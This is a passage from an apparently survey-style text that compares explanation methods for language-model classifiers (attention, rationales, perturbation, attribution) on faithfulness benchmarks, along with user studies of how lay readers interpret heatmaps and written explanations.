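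According to another theorem, in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete if two features are correlated and have equal effects. For every model that relies more on one of them, there is an equally accurate model that relies more on the other. In the paper's simulations, the order of two such features reversed about half the time. If "San" and "Francisco" are equally informative, which one ranks higher may therefore depend on the training run. When one feature has a clearly larger effect, the ranking can be stable.

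### Computation and access

Gradient × input and AttnLRP take one forward and one backward pass for each output they explain. Integrated gradients takes one of each for every point on the line. This is rarely a problem for a classifier, but explaining every token of a 200-token reply with 100 points per token takes 20,000 forward and 20,000 backward passes.

All these methods require the model's weights, so only the developers and people working with open-weight models can use them. For other models, outsiders have to rely on perturbation.

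Two methods from 2026 are designed for decoder models, which generate text one token at a time. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's hybrid of attention and gradients, combines its scores from several layers and repeats the calculation for each generated token. It needs no additional forward passes. Because it sets negative results to zero, it cannot show which words made a token less likely, and its scores do not add up to the output.

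Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, start from the vector that the model's last layer uses to score the predicted token. A representation that points in the same direction as this vector gives the token a high logit. Their method propagates the vector backwards, computing at each layer the direction in the layer below that would have had the same effect, with the activations frozen at their values from the original run. An input token's score is the dot product of its embedding and the vector propagated back to that embedding. The same backward pass also scores attention heads and individual neurons.

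Where a layer multiplies two quantities, the method attributes the product to both, with weights that add up to 1. This avoids the double counting that made gradient × input return 3 and 2 for "not bad". With equal weights, the product of 4 would contribute 2 to each word and the scores would be 1 and 0. For the softmax, Jantsch and colleagues adopt AttnLRP's approximation. They acknowledge that it breaks completeness but accept this in exchange for more stable gradients. On Llama 3.1, their method did better overall than the gradient methods they compared it with. However, their tests replace token embeddings with zeros, so they share the weakness of the zero baseline.

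## The methods compared on the same models

For the phrase "not bad", the methods described so far give these results on the toy model's log-odds scale:

| Method | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, gradient × input, LIME with its default width | 3 | 2 |
| Shapley values, integrated gradients | 1 | 0 |
| Relevance propagation, after rewriting the formula | 1.5 | 0 |
| Anchors, extracted rationale | marked | marked |

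Although every calculation in the table is correct, one heatmap would shade "bad" two thirds as dark as "not", and another would leave it blank. A reader can see why from the toy model's formula. Real models have no such formula, so researchers run several methods on the same model and compare them by measures of faithfulness and plausibility.

### Three tasks and three kinds of network

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, trained BERT, a recurrent network, and a convolutional network, which looks for patterns in short runs of words. The tasks were to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and to judge the sentiment of tweets and of film reviews. They ran LIME, sampled Shapley values, leave-one-out and three gradient methods on each combination of task and network.

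They scored the methods on faithfulness, overlap with words that people marked, how well the scores reveal the model's confidence, and two kinds of consistency. Averaged over all five, a gradient method came first or second in all nine combinations, and LIME came first in two. Because this average mixes faithfulness with plausibility, it does not show which method describes the model best. The faithfulness test alone masks tokens in steps of 10 percent, highest scores first, and measures the area under the curve of the model's performance. Lower is better. These are the results for BERT:

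| Method | Sentence pairs | Tweets | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 56.1 | 56.5 | 49.3 |
| Plain gradients, norm | 38.0 | 39.3 | 49.1 |
| Gradient × input, norm | 37.1 | 37.0 | 50.2 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 57.0 | 55.5 | 64.5 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 42.2 | 59.0 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 56.1 | 53.0 | 65.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 55.2 | 52.2 | 69.0 |

Gradient × input appears twice because it gives a product for each number in a token's embedding, and these products can be combined in two ways. With a gradient of (3, −4) and an embedding of (4, 3), the products are 12 and −12. Their mean is 0 and their norm is about 17. The mean ranks tokens as the sum does, so it corresponds to gradient × input as defined earlier. The mean estimates a word's signed contribution, yet it did about as badly as random scores on the short texts, while the norm, which discards the sign, did best.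 Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging over so many numbers smooths out the differences between words. Another likely cause is that positive and negative products cancel.

On film reviews, no method clearly beat random scores. On tweets, where the task is the same but the texts are about a fortieth as long, the gradient norms beat random scores by 17 to 19 points, so length probably matters. A long review repeats its verdict, so masking some of the clues leaves others in place. BERT's input was also limited to 512 tokens, while the reviews averaged 835, so the end of many reviews was probably cut off. However, the tweet models were trained on about 16 times as many texts, which could also have contributed to the difference.

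The gradient norms also scored highest on plausibility. For BERT on sentence pairs, the average precision against human markings was 0.624 for the norm of gradient × input, 0.537 for leave-one-out, 0.511 for Shapley values, 0.465 for LIME and 0.297 for random scores. But models with faithful explanations did not necessarily have plausible ones. Sampled Shapley values needed about 330 times as many operations as plain gradients on sentence pairs, and about 4,500 times as many on film reviews.

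The results also depended on the network. LIME's overall score on film reviews was 0.604 for BERT and 0.572 for the convolutional network, but 0.233 for the recurrent one, below the 0.343 that random scores reached on the same network. The recurrent network had barely learned the task, with an F1 of 0.567, so there may have been little for LIME to find.

### Models with nothing to explain

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, took this situation to its extreme by training BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on texts of 20 random tokens with random labels. One dataset consisted only of periods and commas. Because the labels were random, the models performed at chance level. If neither the model nor the explanation method favors any position, the highest-scoring token should fall equally often on each of the 20 positions.

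They measured the departure from this even spread with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. On the periods and commas, plain gradients had a distance of 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, because they strongly favored the start of the text. LIME's distances were 0.23 and 0.07, respectively. Averaged over six gradient and perturbation methods, ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT on two datasets and the same on the third. BERT had less bias towards particular words or punctuation marks on all three.

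It is hard to say how much of this bias comes from the methods. The output of a model trained on noise may really depend on the first token, in which case a method that marks that token is right. Kamp and colleagues reply that the methods disagree about the same trained model, so at least some of them must add their own bias. The table for "not bad" shows another possibility, that the methods measure different things.

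In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method whose preferred positions differed most from the others' was also the furthest from an even spread. A method that differs from all the rest is therefore suspect, although four of the six methods used gradients, so their results were not independent. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency would not have revealed the problem. Both were close to zero for every method on the dataset for which Kamp and co-authors report them, because removing a token hardly changes the output of a model that has learned nothing.

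A second experiment used real sentences and models that recognized texts about causes and effects almost perfectly. Each positive text contained three causal sentences, and the data included all six orders of the three. BERT's explanations leaned towards the last sentence. For ModernBERT, a version of SHAP had a distance of 0.11 and LIME only 0.01. Kamp and co-authors also cite earlier work in which methods disagreed about the most important word but often chose words from the same phrase. Marking whole phrases might therefore hide some of the disagreement.

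### Attention in the comparison

Huang and Chan compared the last layer's attention weights with four attribution methods and two perturbation methods. They used Llama 3.1 and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One of the perturbation methods, Value Zeroing, blanks out a token's representation inside the model. The other, ReAGent, uses a smaller language model to suggest replacements.

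Correcting for the amount of retained text made a large difference. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average, plain gradients 21 and Value Zeroing 8. In the uncorrected sufficiency test (higher is better in this version), random scores got 0.132, attention 0.052 and the attribution methods 0.086 to 0.089. Once every method kept the same amount of text, random scores came last on average for both models, and the other methods, apart from ReAGent, were within 0.02 of each other.

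The corrected comprehensiveness test distinguished the methods from chance less well. For one of the two models, random scores averaged 0.499, the same as integrated gradients and slightly more than plain gradients. For the other, Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, led with 0.919, but the averages depend heavily on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. Without it, Value Zeroing and attention would rank first and second, at 0.568 and 0.567, and Grad-ELLM fourth, at 0.550. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers in Grad-ELLM for each dataset and model based on its results on these same measures, while most other methods ran with default settings.

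An older kind of test, which deletes the top-ranked tokens and records how often the label flips, shows a clear dependence on the task. Higher is better:

| Method | Film reviews, Llama | Film reviews, Mistral | BoolQ, Llama | BoolQ, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 0.257 | 0.272 | 0.239 | 0.278 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.262 | 0.242 | 0.249 | 0.258 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.196 | 0.197 | 0.296 | 0.304 |
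| Integrated gradients | 0.169 | 0.173 | 0.285 | 0.281 |
| Plain gradients | 0.168 | 0.190 | 0.296 | 0.306 |
| Random scores | 0.177 | 0.189 | 0.229 | 0.234 |

On film reviews, attention and Value Zeroing are well ahead, and integrated gradients do worse than random scores. On BoolQ, all three attribution methods beat attention. The reversal occurs in both models, so it probably comes from the task. Anyone who tested on only one of these datasets would have chosen the wrong family of methods for the other.

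Attention did better on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters than the debate of 2019 would suggest. It had the best average sufficiency and was second to Grad-ELLM in comprehensiveness. Random scores beat three of the four attribution methods in comprehensiveness. These results do not prove that attention explains these models, because the tests set embeddings to zero, an input that the models never received in training.

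### Tests that resemble the methods they score

Huang and Chan point out that Value Zeroing is in theory unbeatable in a deletion test based on probabilities, because it directly measures the effect of zeroing tokens. They recorded flipped labels instead, which weakens this advantage but probably does not remove it.

The confidence test of Atanasova and co-authors has a similar weakness, because the perturbation methods build their scores from changes in the model's confidence. Atanasova and co-authors expected these methods to do best. They tried to predict the model's confidence from the difference between the importance scores for the chosen label and those for the other labels. For BERT on tweets, the average error was 0.073 with sampled Shapley values, 0.084 with LIME and 0.085 to 0.086 with the gradient methods. BERT is nearly always confident, so they repeated the test with extra copies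 of the less confident cases. The errors rose to 0.169, 0.232 and 0.237 to 0.261, in the same order. The result is still useful for a user who wants to know how sure the model is, though showing the probability itself would be simpler.

Even the choice of which deletions to count can decide the winner. Infidelity, another measure of faithfulness, is the average squared difference between the change that the scores predict and the change that occurs. In the toy model, deleting "not" lowers the log-odds by 3, deleting "bad" lowers them by 2, and deleting both lowers them by 1:

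| Deletions in the test | Leave-one-out (3 and 2) | Shapley values (1 and 0) |
|---|---|---|
| single words only | 0 | 4 |
| single words and the pair | 5.33 | 2.67 |

Leave-one-out is perfect when the test deletes one word at a time, and worse than Shapley values when the test also deletes the pair.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* uses infidelity along with comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a deletion curve. It compares its score with gradient × input, Gradient Shapley, LIME, leave-one-out and ReAGent on six language models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Its score was the best or close to the best in most cases. But its deletion test replaces tokens instead of removing them, much as the score does. The comparison also uses only seven prompts, which are too few to rank methods.

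Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, judge methods by their agreement with another language model, GPT-4.1, which they asked to rank the words that justify each label, leaving out very common words. Their new method follows how a model's internal states change from token to token. On three fine-tuned models, it matched GPT-4.1's rankings far better than integrated gradients and a gradient version of SHAP. This is evidence of plausibility, since GPT-4.1's rankings agreed fairly well with those of two human annotators, but it cannot show faithfulness. For example, a method that correctly exposed a classifier's reliance on "the" and "a" would score badly, because the reference rankings leave out such words.

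New methods thus tend to score best in the papers that introduce them, as they do in all three of the 2026 comparisons above. Researchers naturally choose measures that capture what they designed their method to do, so this need not be bad faith. Still, comparisons by people with no method of their own, such as Atanasova and co-authors or Kamp and co-authors, deserve more weight.

### Sentences from classroom transcripts

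*From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) compared SHAP with language models that pick out their own evidence. The texts were transcripts of 15-minute segments of elementary mathematics lessons, in which experts had rated the quality of the teacher's feedback from 1 to 7. Eight fine-tuned BERT-type models predicted the ratings, and SHAP scored each sentence's contribution to the prediction. Nine larger language models predicted the ratings from a prompt and listed the ten sentences that mattered most.

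The two approaches selected very different sentences. Their sets of ten had an average overlap of 0.085, meaning they shared one or two sentences. Both selected mostly teacher sentences, but a random selection would too, since about 70 percent of the sentences came from teachers.

To test faithfulness, Bueno and colleagues removed the ten sentences one after another and had the same model rescore the transcript each time. The score changed by an average of 0.005 to 0.033 points per sentence for the fine-tuned models with SHAP, and 0.003 to 0.039 for the language models with their own lists. Removing random sentences of similar length barely changed the score. The two ranges overlap almost completely, so this test alone does not show that SHAP is more faithful.

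The measure also has two blind spots. Because each change starts from the previous score, the intermediate scores cancel out:

average change = (score of the full transcript − score without all ten sentences) / 10

It therefore depends on which ten sentences a method chose, but not on their order. The changes also keep their signs, so if removing the sentences raises one transcript's score and lowers another's, the average can be close to zero even though both scores changed.

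The stronger evidence for SHAP comes from exchanging the lists of sentences. Removing the sentences listed by the language models changed the fine-tuned models' scores much less than removing those listed by SHAP. Removing SHAP's top sentence also often changed a language model's score at once. Bueno and co-authors conclude that SHAP is the more faithful method. This seems right for the fine-tuned models, but they had learned little: their average error was 0.96 to 1.00 points, no better than the 0.96 from always guessing the same rating. The study also never applied SHAP directly to the language models, so its results don't fully separate the effect of the explanation method from that of the model.

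### Probabilities close to 0 or 1

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) examines a new kind of language model that takes a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each in a single run, without writing any text. Such models suit perturbation methods, which can use the probabilities directly. The paper applies leave-one-out, LIME and Kernel SHAP to seven of these models, on tasks whose inputs include sentence pairs, emergency notes and attempts to manipulate a model through its prompt.

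Delaunay found no consistent benefit on ordinary text from computing Kernel SHAP on log-odds rather than probabilities. Log-odds should have helped, because these models often give their top answer a probability above 0.95, where a large change in log-odds barely moves the probability.

The audit also includes planted rules, where the right explanation is known. Some instructions told the model to change its answer if a code word such as "velvet" appeared. Others named two or three words and required any one of them, or both of a pair, to appear. To detect such rules, Delaunay computed scores for pairs of words. For "not bad", the pair's score is the output with both words, minus the outputs with each word alone, plus the output with neither: 1 − (−1) − (−2) + 0 = 4. This measures the interaction, which single-word scores split between the two words. For the planted rules, log-odds were better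 at revealing pairs in which either word was enough, and probabilities were better for pairs in which both were necessary. The best scale depends on the kind of rule, and users usually don't know that in advance.

For one type of question about sentence pairs, Delaunay also measured how well Kernel SHAP's linear model reproduced the outputs for the altered texts. The median R² was 0.028 for probabilities and 0.333 for log-odds, where 1 is a perfect fit. The two figures are not directly comparable because they concern different quantities. With a fit this poor, the scores can't be relied on to predict what the model will do when several words are missing.

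Speed is less of an obstacle than it used to be. On a single consumer graphics card, an explanation from 512 altered texts took 13 to 54 seconds for the five faster models and 290 seconds for a slower model.

### The four families side by side

None of these studies covers all four families:

| Study | Attention weights | Extracted rationales | Input perturbation | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
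| Atanasova and colleagues | no | no | yes | yes |
| Kamp and colleagues | no | no | yes | yes |
| Huang and Chan | yes | no | yes | yes |
| *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* | no | no | yes | yes |
| Bueno and colleagues | no | only sentences that language models picked | yes | no |
| Joshi and colleagues | no | no | no | yes |
| Delaunay | no | no | yes | no |

No study in the table tests a trained selector, because a selector comes with its own predictor. Its extract explains that predictor, not the model that the other methods explain. One solution would be to train a transformer on random fragments of text, as Jethani and colleagues do, and add a selector afterwards. Attention, perturbation and attribution could then explain the same predictor as the selector, and deletion tests would use inputs like those the predictor was trained on.

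Until someone runs such a comparison, a summary of the four families has to combine results from different models and tasks:

| Family | Evidence on faithfulness | Evidence on plausibility | Form of output | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Mixed: models can hide what they use, but last-layer attention did well on film reviews in recent language models | On beer reviews, 65 to 88 percent of the top words came from the right sentences | A share for each token, without a sign; often scattered words and separators | The model's internals | Almost nothing extra: 0.3 seconds per film review on an 8-billion-parameter model |
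| Extracted rationales | The predictor sees only the extract, but the selector sees everything and can pass on a code | On beer reviews, 80 to 98 percent of the words came from the right sentences | A part of the text, often a whole phrase | Control over training | Training of one or two extra networks, then little per text |
| Input perturbation | Exact for the deletions it performs; weak in the 2020 masking tests on BERT; stronger on film reviews in recent models | Less overlap with human markings than gradient norms for BERT on sentence pairs | Usually a signed score for each word or passage; Anchors give a set of words | Usually only the model's outputs | From one run per word to thousands of runs per text |
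| Attribution | Best on short texts in 2020; good on yes-or-no questions in recent models, but close to random on film reviews | Highest overlap for BERT in 2020, when using norms | A score for each token, with or without a sign | The model's weights | One forward and one backward pass; integrated gradients usually need 20 to 300 of each |

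## What lay readers take from marked text

Comparisons of faithfulness assume that readers interpret the marks as intended. On a heatmap, readers should judge a dark word more important than a light one, and two words of the same shade equally important. Several studies have tested whether people without training do so, and whether the marks help them guess a text's label. Most participants were crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online.

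### Word length and other distractions

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews. Red shading behind each word supposedly indicated how much the word had mattered to a sentiment model. Participants rated one word in each sentence from 1 to 7 for how important they thought it was to the model, which gave 7,500 ratings. The shading was based on random scores, because the researchers wanted to know how people read shading in general, and a real model's scores can look senseless too.

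If people read heatmaps as intended, only the shade should affect the ratings. Schuff and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimates the effect of each property of a word separately and allows for participants who generally rate high or low. The shade had by far the largest effect, but several irrelevant properties also affected the ratings. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters, probably because longer words have a larger patch of color behind them, and then fell. Words in long sentences got lower ratings, and ratings rose gradually over the 150 sentences.

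Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral words of the same shade. This suggests that people were partly judging which words would have mattered to them, which was not what they had been asked. One participant gave a shaded period a rating of 3 "even though the AI coded it as red color".

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers, who rated words in sentences that a model had supposedly checked for factual accuracy (3,750 ratings). They then ran it in English with scores that integrated gradients had computed for a real sentiment model. In this third study, 60 new participants gave 9,000 ratings, a third of them for ordinary heatmaps and the rest for two alternative displays. These are the properties that significantly affected the ratings of ordinary heatmaps:

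| Property | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shade | yes | yes | yes |
| Word length | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no |
| How many sentences the person had already seen | yes | yes | no |
| Rank of the shade within the sentence | yes | no | yes |
| Positive or negative meaning | yes | not tested | no |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes |
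| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no |

With so many properties tested, an effect that appears only once could be due to chance. The two later studies also had fewer heatmap ratings than the first, so they could have missed small effects. The effect of word length is the most reliable finding. The effect of positive or negative meaning did not recur with integrated gradients, perhaps because random shading gives people more reason to doubt what they see and rely on their own judgement.

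These effects could matter for negation. "Not" is short and has no strong sentiment of its own, so if a heatmap gives "not" and "terrible" the same shade, "terrible" will probably look more important. However, Schuff and colleagues only had participants rate words, and did not test whether such distortions are large enough to mislead people about what the model would do.

### Neighboring words

People read in phrases, but most heatmaps score words or pieces of words. In the follow-up study *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues tested whether the shade of "New" changes how important "York" looks. They showed 150 sentences from Wikipedia to 100 crowdworkers, of whom 64 saw random scores and 36 saw SHAP values from a real model. They counted two neighboring words as a phrase if the words formed a grammatical unit and occurred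 together unusually often.

When the scores were random, readers rated a moderately shaded word closer to its left neighbor's shade if the two formed a phrase. Neighbors outside the phrase had the opposite effect, so a word looked less important next to a darker one. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that people view a phrase as a whole, which blends its shades, but compare unrelated words one by one, which exaggerates the differences.

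The leave-one-out heatmap of "not bad" shades "bad" moderately and "not" more darkly, so readers who see the two words as one phrase will probably overrate "bad".

The details are less certain than the general finding. Two of the three significant effects with random scores only just passed the usual threshold (p = 0.038 and 0.049). With SHAP values, it was the right neighbor within a phrase that influenced the rating, sometimes pulling it towards the neighbor's own shade and sometimes pushing it away. Jacovi and colleagues describe their results as a proof that such effects exist in one plausible setting. They also found the effect of word length again with both kinds of scores, so it has now appeared in all five analyses.

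### Bar charts, corrected colors and word lists

Schuff and colleagues tested two alternative displays, one of which was a bar chart. Each word had a bar of the same width, separate from the text, so a long word got no more color than a short one. The bars also had a fixed top and bottom. As expected, the effect of word length disappeared. Most of the other effects remained, including that of a word's rank within the sentence, which they had expected the fixed scale to remove.

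In the other display, the researchers corrected the colors. They used data from their first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made those words lighter or darker. This removed the drift in ratings over time but distorted the effect of word length in a new way. A developer could combine bars with a few practice examples, though nobody in these studies tested that combination.

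People may read a bar chart correctly and still learn nothing useful from it. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, showed all their explanations as bar charts, though their models predicted rental prices from tables, not text. Each of 796 crowdworkers compared the explanations of two models ten times and chose the model they thought would be more accurate. They were right in 61.6 percent of cases with SHAP values and 54.8 percent with random bars. With one set of features, SHAP's advantage was only 3 points.

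The random bars contained no information, so these participants should have been right half the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that some picked the model with the lower displayed error, against the instructions. Without the random bars for comparison, researchers would have credited the explanations with all accuracy above 50 percent.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) examines an experiment in which people judged whether texts were deceptive, and reports that LIME heatmaps, similar example texts and randomly shaded words all reliably improved their decisions. An improvement after seeing a heatmap is therefore not evidence that people learned anything from which words were highlighted.

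A more radical alternative to marking the text is to list the words that matter to the model in general. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers study classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, then edit new reviews to make the model less confident in its original label. When the classifier was BERT, popular explanations of single outputs did not help participants, but word weights from a simple linear model trained to imitate BERT did.

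Someone editing a review needs to know what effect new words would have. Marks on the original text cannot show this, whichever family of methods produced them.

### Guessing the label from a few words

None of these experiments compares the families of methods with each other. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, come closest, with attention, attribution and perturbation on the same BERT models. They took 100 film reviews and 100 news articles that the models had labelled correctly, and showed crowdworkers only the 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 highest-scoring words, with dots in place of the others. The workers guessed the label or answered that they did not know. Five people judged each case, and it counted as correct if the right label got more votes than any other answer. These are the percentages of correct cases:

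| Method | Film reviews, 5 words | Film reviews, 40 words | News, 5 words | News, 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 74 | 87 | 79 | 80 |
| Plain gradients | 75 | 85 | 65 | 77 |
| Attention, average of all layers | 66 | 84 | 73 | 80 |
| Attention, last layer | 53 | 78 | 56 | 81 |
| DeepLIFT | 52 | 67 | 61 | 77 |
| Gradient × input | 46 | 52 | 61 | 74 |
| LIME | 30 | 44 | 33 | 75 |
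| Random words | 25 | 54 | 46 | 73 |

Integrated gradients, an attribution method, did best overall on both datasets. But on film reviews, two other attribution methods, DeepLIFT and gradient × input, did far worse than integrated gradients and also worse than both versions of attention. The choice of attribution method therefore mattered more than the choice between attribution and attention.

Overall, LIME did no better than random words. In an earlier study that Lu and colleagues cite, it had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency of all the methods on film reviews. Their explanation is that automatic and human evaluations can differ. The words that affect a model most may indeed mean little to a person, as when a classifier relies on "the" and "a". But Lu and colleagues ran every method with its default settings, and LIME is sensitive to its settings, so its scores may have been noisy.

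The experiment measures how well the words convey the right label, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Lu and colleagues also tried it on texts that the models had mislabelled. With five words from integrated gradients, people identified the true label for only 21 percent of these film reviews, compared with 74 percent before. The words may have correctly reflected the model's mistakes, but these reviews may also have been harder, since accuracy with random words fell too, from 25 to 19 percent.

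Showing more words did not always help. With integrated gradients, people labelled 28 of 100 film reviews correctly from a small number of words but not from some larger number. In one negative review, people recognized the criticism when shown ten words, including "problem" and "ruins", but not when shown 20 or more. Lu and colleagues point out that this rarely happens with pictures, where a viewer who has recognized a cat will still recognize it when more of the picture appears. In a text, one more word can reverse the meaning, as "not" does before "bad".

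### Short extracts

Systems that extract rationales usually favor short, connected passages, on the assumption that people understand these most easily. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested the assumption about length in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* They trained a selector-predictor model that can produce extracts of any chosen length, and applied it to 100 film reviews that it labelled correctly. Crowdworkers saw an extract of 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 percent of a review and guessed whether the whole review was positive or negative. Other workers saw the same amounts of text, but made up of words chosen at random from the review. No worker saw the same review twice.

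People who saw extracts of 10 percent matched the model's label with an accuracy of 0.61, compared with 0.63 for random words. Longer extracts did better than random words. At 20 percent, the F1 scores were 0.67 for negative reviews and 0.74 for positive ones, compared with 0.64 and 0.71 for random words. At 40 percent, they were 0.80 and 0.81, compared with 0.70 and 0.71. The gains levelled off beyond 40 percent. Most earlier studies had extracted 10 to 30 percent of these reviews, which is probably too little for a reader who sees nothing else.

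Negation may be part of the reason. Shen and colleagues give the example of an extract that keeps "life-affirming" from a review but drops the "not" before it. A predictor can learn to cope with such extracts, but a person will take the words at face value.

The result does not show that short extracts are worse than random words. The difference at 10 percent is small, and the accompanying significance test compares how often people guessed "positive" or "negative", not how often they were right. The workers also saw the extracts without the rest of the review. A reader who sees a short highlight in the full text can read the words around it and would notice a "not" that the highlight left out. The study therefore applies mainly to extracts shown in place of the full text.

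The study by Shen and colleagues also doesn't settle whether connected phrases suit readers better than scattered words. The selector favored unbroken passages, but the researchers accounted for the same preference when they chose the random words. Connected random passages can convey a lot, since a tenth of a long film review may be dozens of words.

This may also explain why people did so well with only five words in the experiment by Lu and colleagues, where random words were scattered and conveyed little. Another possible reason is that integrated gradients explained a model that was given the full text, while the extracts only had to work for a predictor trained together with the selector. A predictor and selector trained this way can come to rely on clues that mean nothing to people.

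### Explanations in sentences

Since marks give no reasons, researchers have tried turning them into sentences. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2022) compared four kinds of explanation for BERT's labels: heatmaps from integrated gradients, extracted rationales, fixed sentence templates that name the highest-scoring words, and free text written by GPT-3.5, which was given the input with a score after each word. Ten people guessed BERT's label from the input and one explanation, then rated how easy the explanation was to understand, from 1 to 7. They had little or no experience with explanation methods, but they had studied computational linguistics, so they were not quite lay readers.

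| | Heatmap | Extracted rationale | Template | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, correct guesses | 90.8% | 85.9% | 87.5% | 94.1% |
| Film reviews, ease of understanding | 4.35 | 4.00 | 4.67 | 5.88 |
| News, correct guesses | 79.8% | – | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| News, ease of understanding | 5.02 | – | 4.90 | 5.77 |

On film reviews, GPT-3.5's text was the easiest to understand and the most useful for guessing the label. On news articles, people still found it the easiest to understand, but it led to the fewest correct guesses by a small margin. When BERT had mislabelled an article, people guessed its label in 64.5 percent of cases with GPT-3.5's text and in 70.2 percent with heatmaps.

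The sentences did not always match the scores either. In one case, GPT-3.5 turned "good premise" into "bad premise". It interpreted negative scores correctly in all of its explanations of news articles, but in only 72.5 percent of its explanations of film reviews. GPT-3.5 dates from early 2023, and today's models would probably copy and interpret the scores more reliably, but a reader who sees only the sentences still cannot check them against the scores.

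### Fake reviews and the preference for written reasons

A much larger study of lay readers also found a strong preference for written explanations. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, recruited 166 people with experience of online shopping and showed each of them six product reviews, some genuine and some fake. Each review came with two explanations, a heatmap of the review computed by relevance propagation and a short text by ChatGPT that listed reasons. Participants compared the two on several questions, using a five-point scale from "much better word-highlighting" (−2) to "much better language-based" (+2).

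The written explanations won on all six scales. Here d is the average preference divided by the standard deviation, and values above 0.8 usually count as large:

| Scale | Average preference for the written explanation | d |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| Satisfaction | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Trust | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 | 1.03 |
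| Less mental effort | 0.83 | 0.66 |

Naveed and colleagues treated the 996 ratings on each scale as if each came from a different person, although each person gave six. This makes the results look more certain than they are, but preferences this strong would still be clear if each person's six ratings counted as one.

The participants' comments partly explain the preference. Many found the highlights arbitrary, and one asked for a note beside them explaining why the words were relevant. A few liked the highlights because they were quick to read, and several wanted both kinds of explanation.

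The six scales overlap too much to count as six separate advantages. Satisfaction and understandability correlated at 0.99, and all the correlations among the scales other than mental effort were at least 0.87. People apparently formed one overall impression and expressed it in nearly every answer. The understandability rating is therefore a weak measure of comprehensibility, because it cannot be separated from how much people liked the explanation. Participants also did not have to predict what the classifier would do.

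The comparison also favored the written explanations in several ways that help explain why readers found them convincing. Naveed and colleagues had first interviewed ten people about how they recognize fake reviews. The interviewees distrusted long and elaborate reviews, contradictions and sales talk, and trusted reviews that mentioned both good and bad points. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to reason from such cues and then produce a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language".

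The task was also poorly suited to highlighting. Naveed and colleagues stress that genuine and fake reviews use much the same words, whereas a film review usually contains words that show whether the reviewer liked the film. The highlighted text in their example also lacks capital letters and punctuation, which makes it harder to read.

A more basic problem is that the two explanations concerned different models. The highlights came from a trained classifier, while ChatGPT judged each review itself and explained its own judgement. Naveed and colleagues did not test whether ChatGPT's explanations were faithful to either model. They argue that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for helping people make sense of a decision. This may be true for a shopper who wants advice about a review, but it is not true for someone who needs to know why a particular classifier deleted it.

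ChatGPT had also labelled all six reviews correctly, so the study cannot show whether people would have noticed a wrong label if it came with a fluent explanation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), which used tables instead of text, gives some reason for concern. It found that people followed an AI's prediction more often when it came with a neutrally worded written explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. The explanations had no significant effect on how often their decisions were right.

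Relevance propagation was the only highlighting method in the comparison. Highlights from attention weights, a trained selector or LIME might have done as badly, or better. The study is evidence that these readers preferred written reasons to highlighted words for this task, but it does not show that attribution suits lay readers less well than the other three families.

### Problems of highlighting and problems of attribution

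The effects of word length and neighboring words occurred even with random scores, so they must come from the way people read shaded text. Studies have since found the effect of word length with integrated gradients, an attribution method, and with SHAP values, which come from perturbation. A heatmap of attention weights looks the same as these, so it probably has the same problem.

Extracted rationales are a partial exception. They are usually marked in one shade, so readers cannot misjudge differences between shades, although a long word still takes up more of the marked area. None of these studies measured how much importance people give to words highlighted in a single shade.

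Marks in any of the four families also do not show how words relate to each other. One of the fake reviews described the product as both a Christmas gift for a daughter and a birthday gift for a son, and ChatGPT's text pointed out the contradiction. A heatmap could shade both passages, but the reader would have to work out what was wrong. Shading "not" and "bad" likewise does not show that "not" reverses "bad". An anchor or an extract that contains both words comes closest, because it presents them as a unit.

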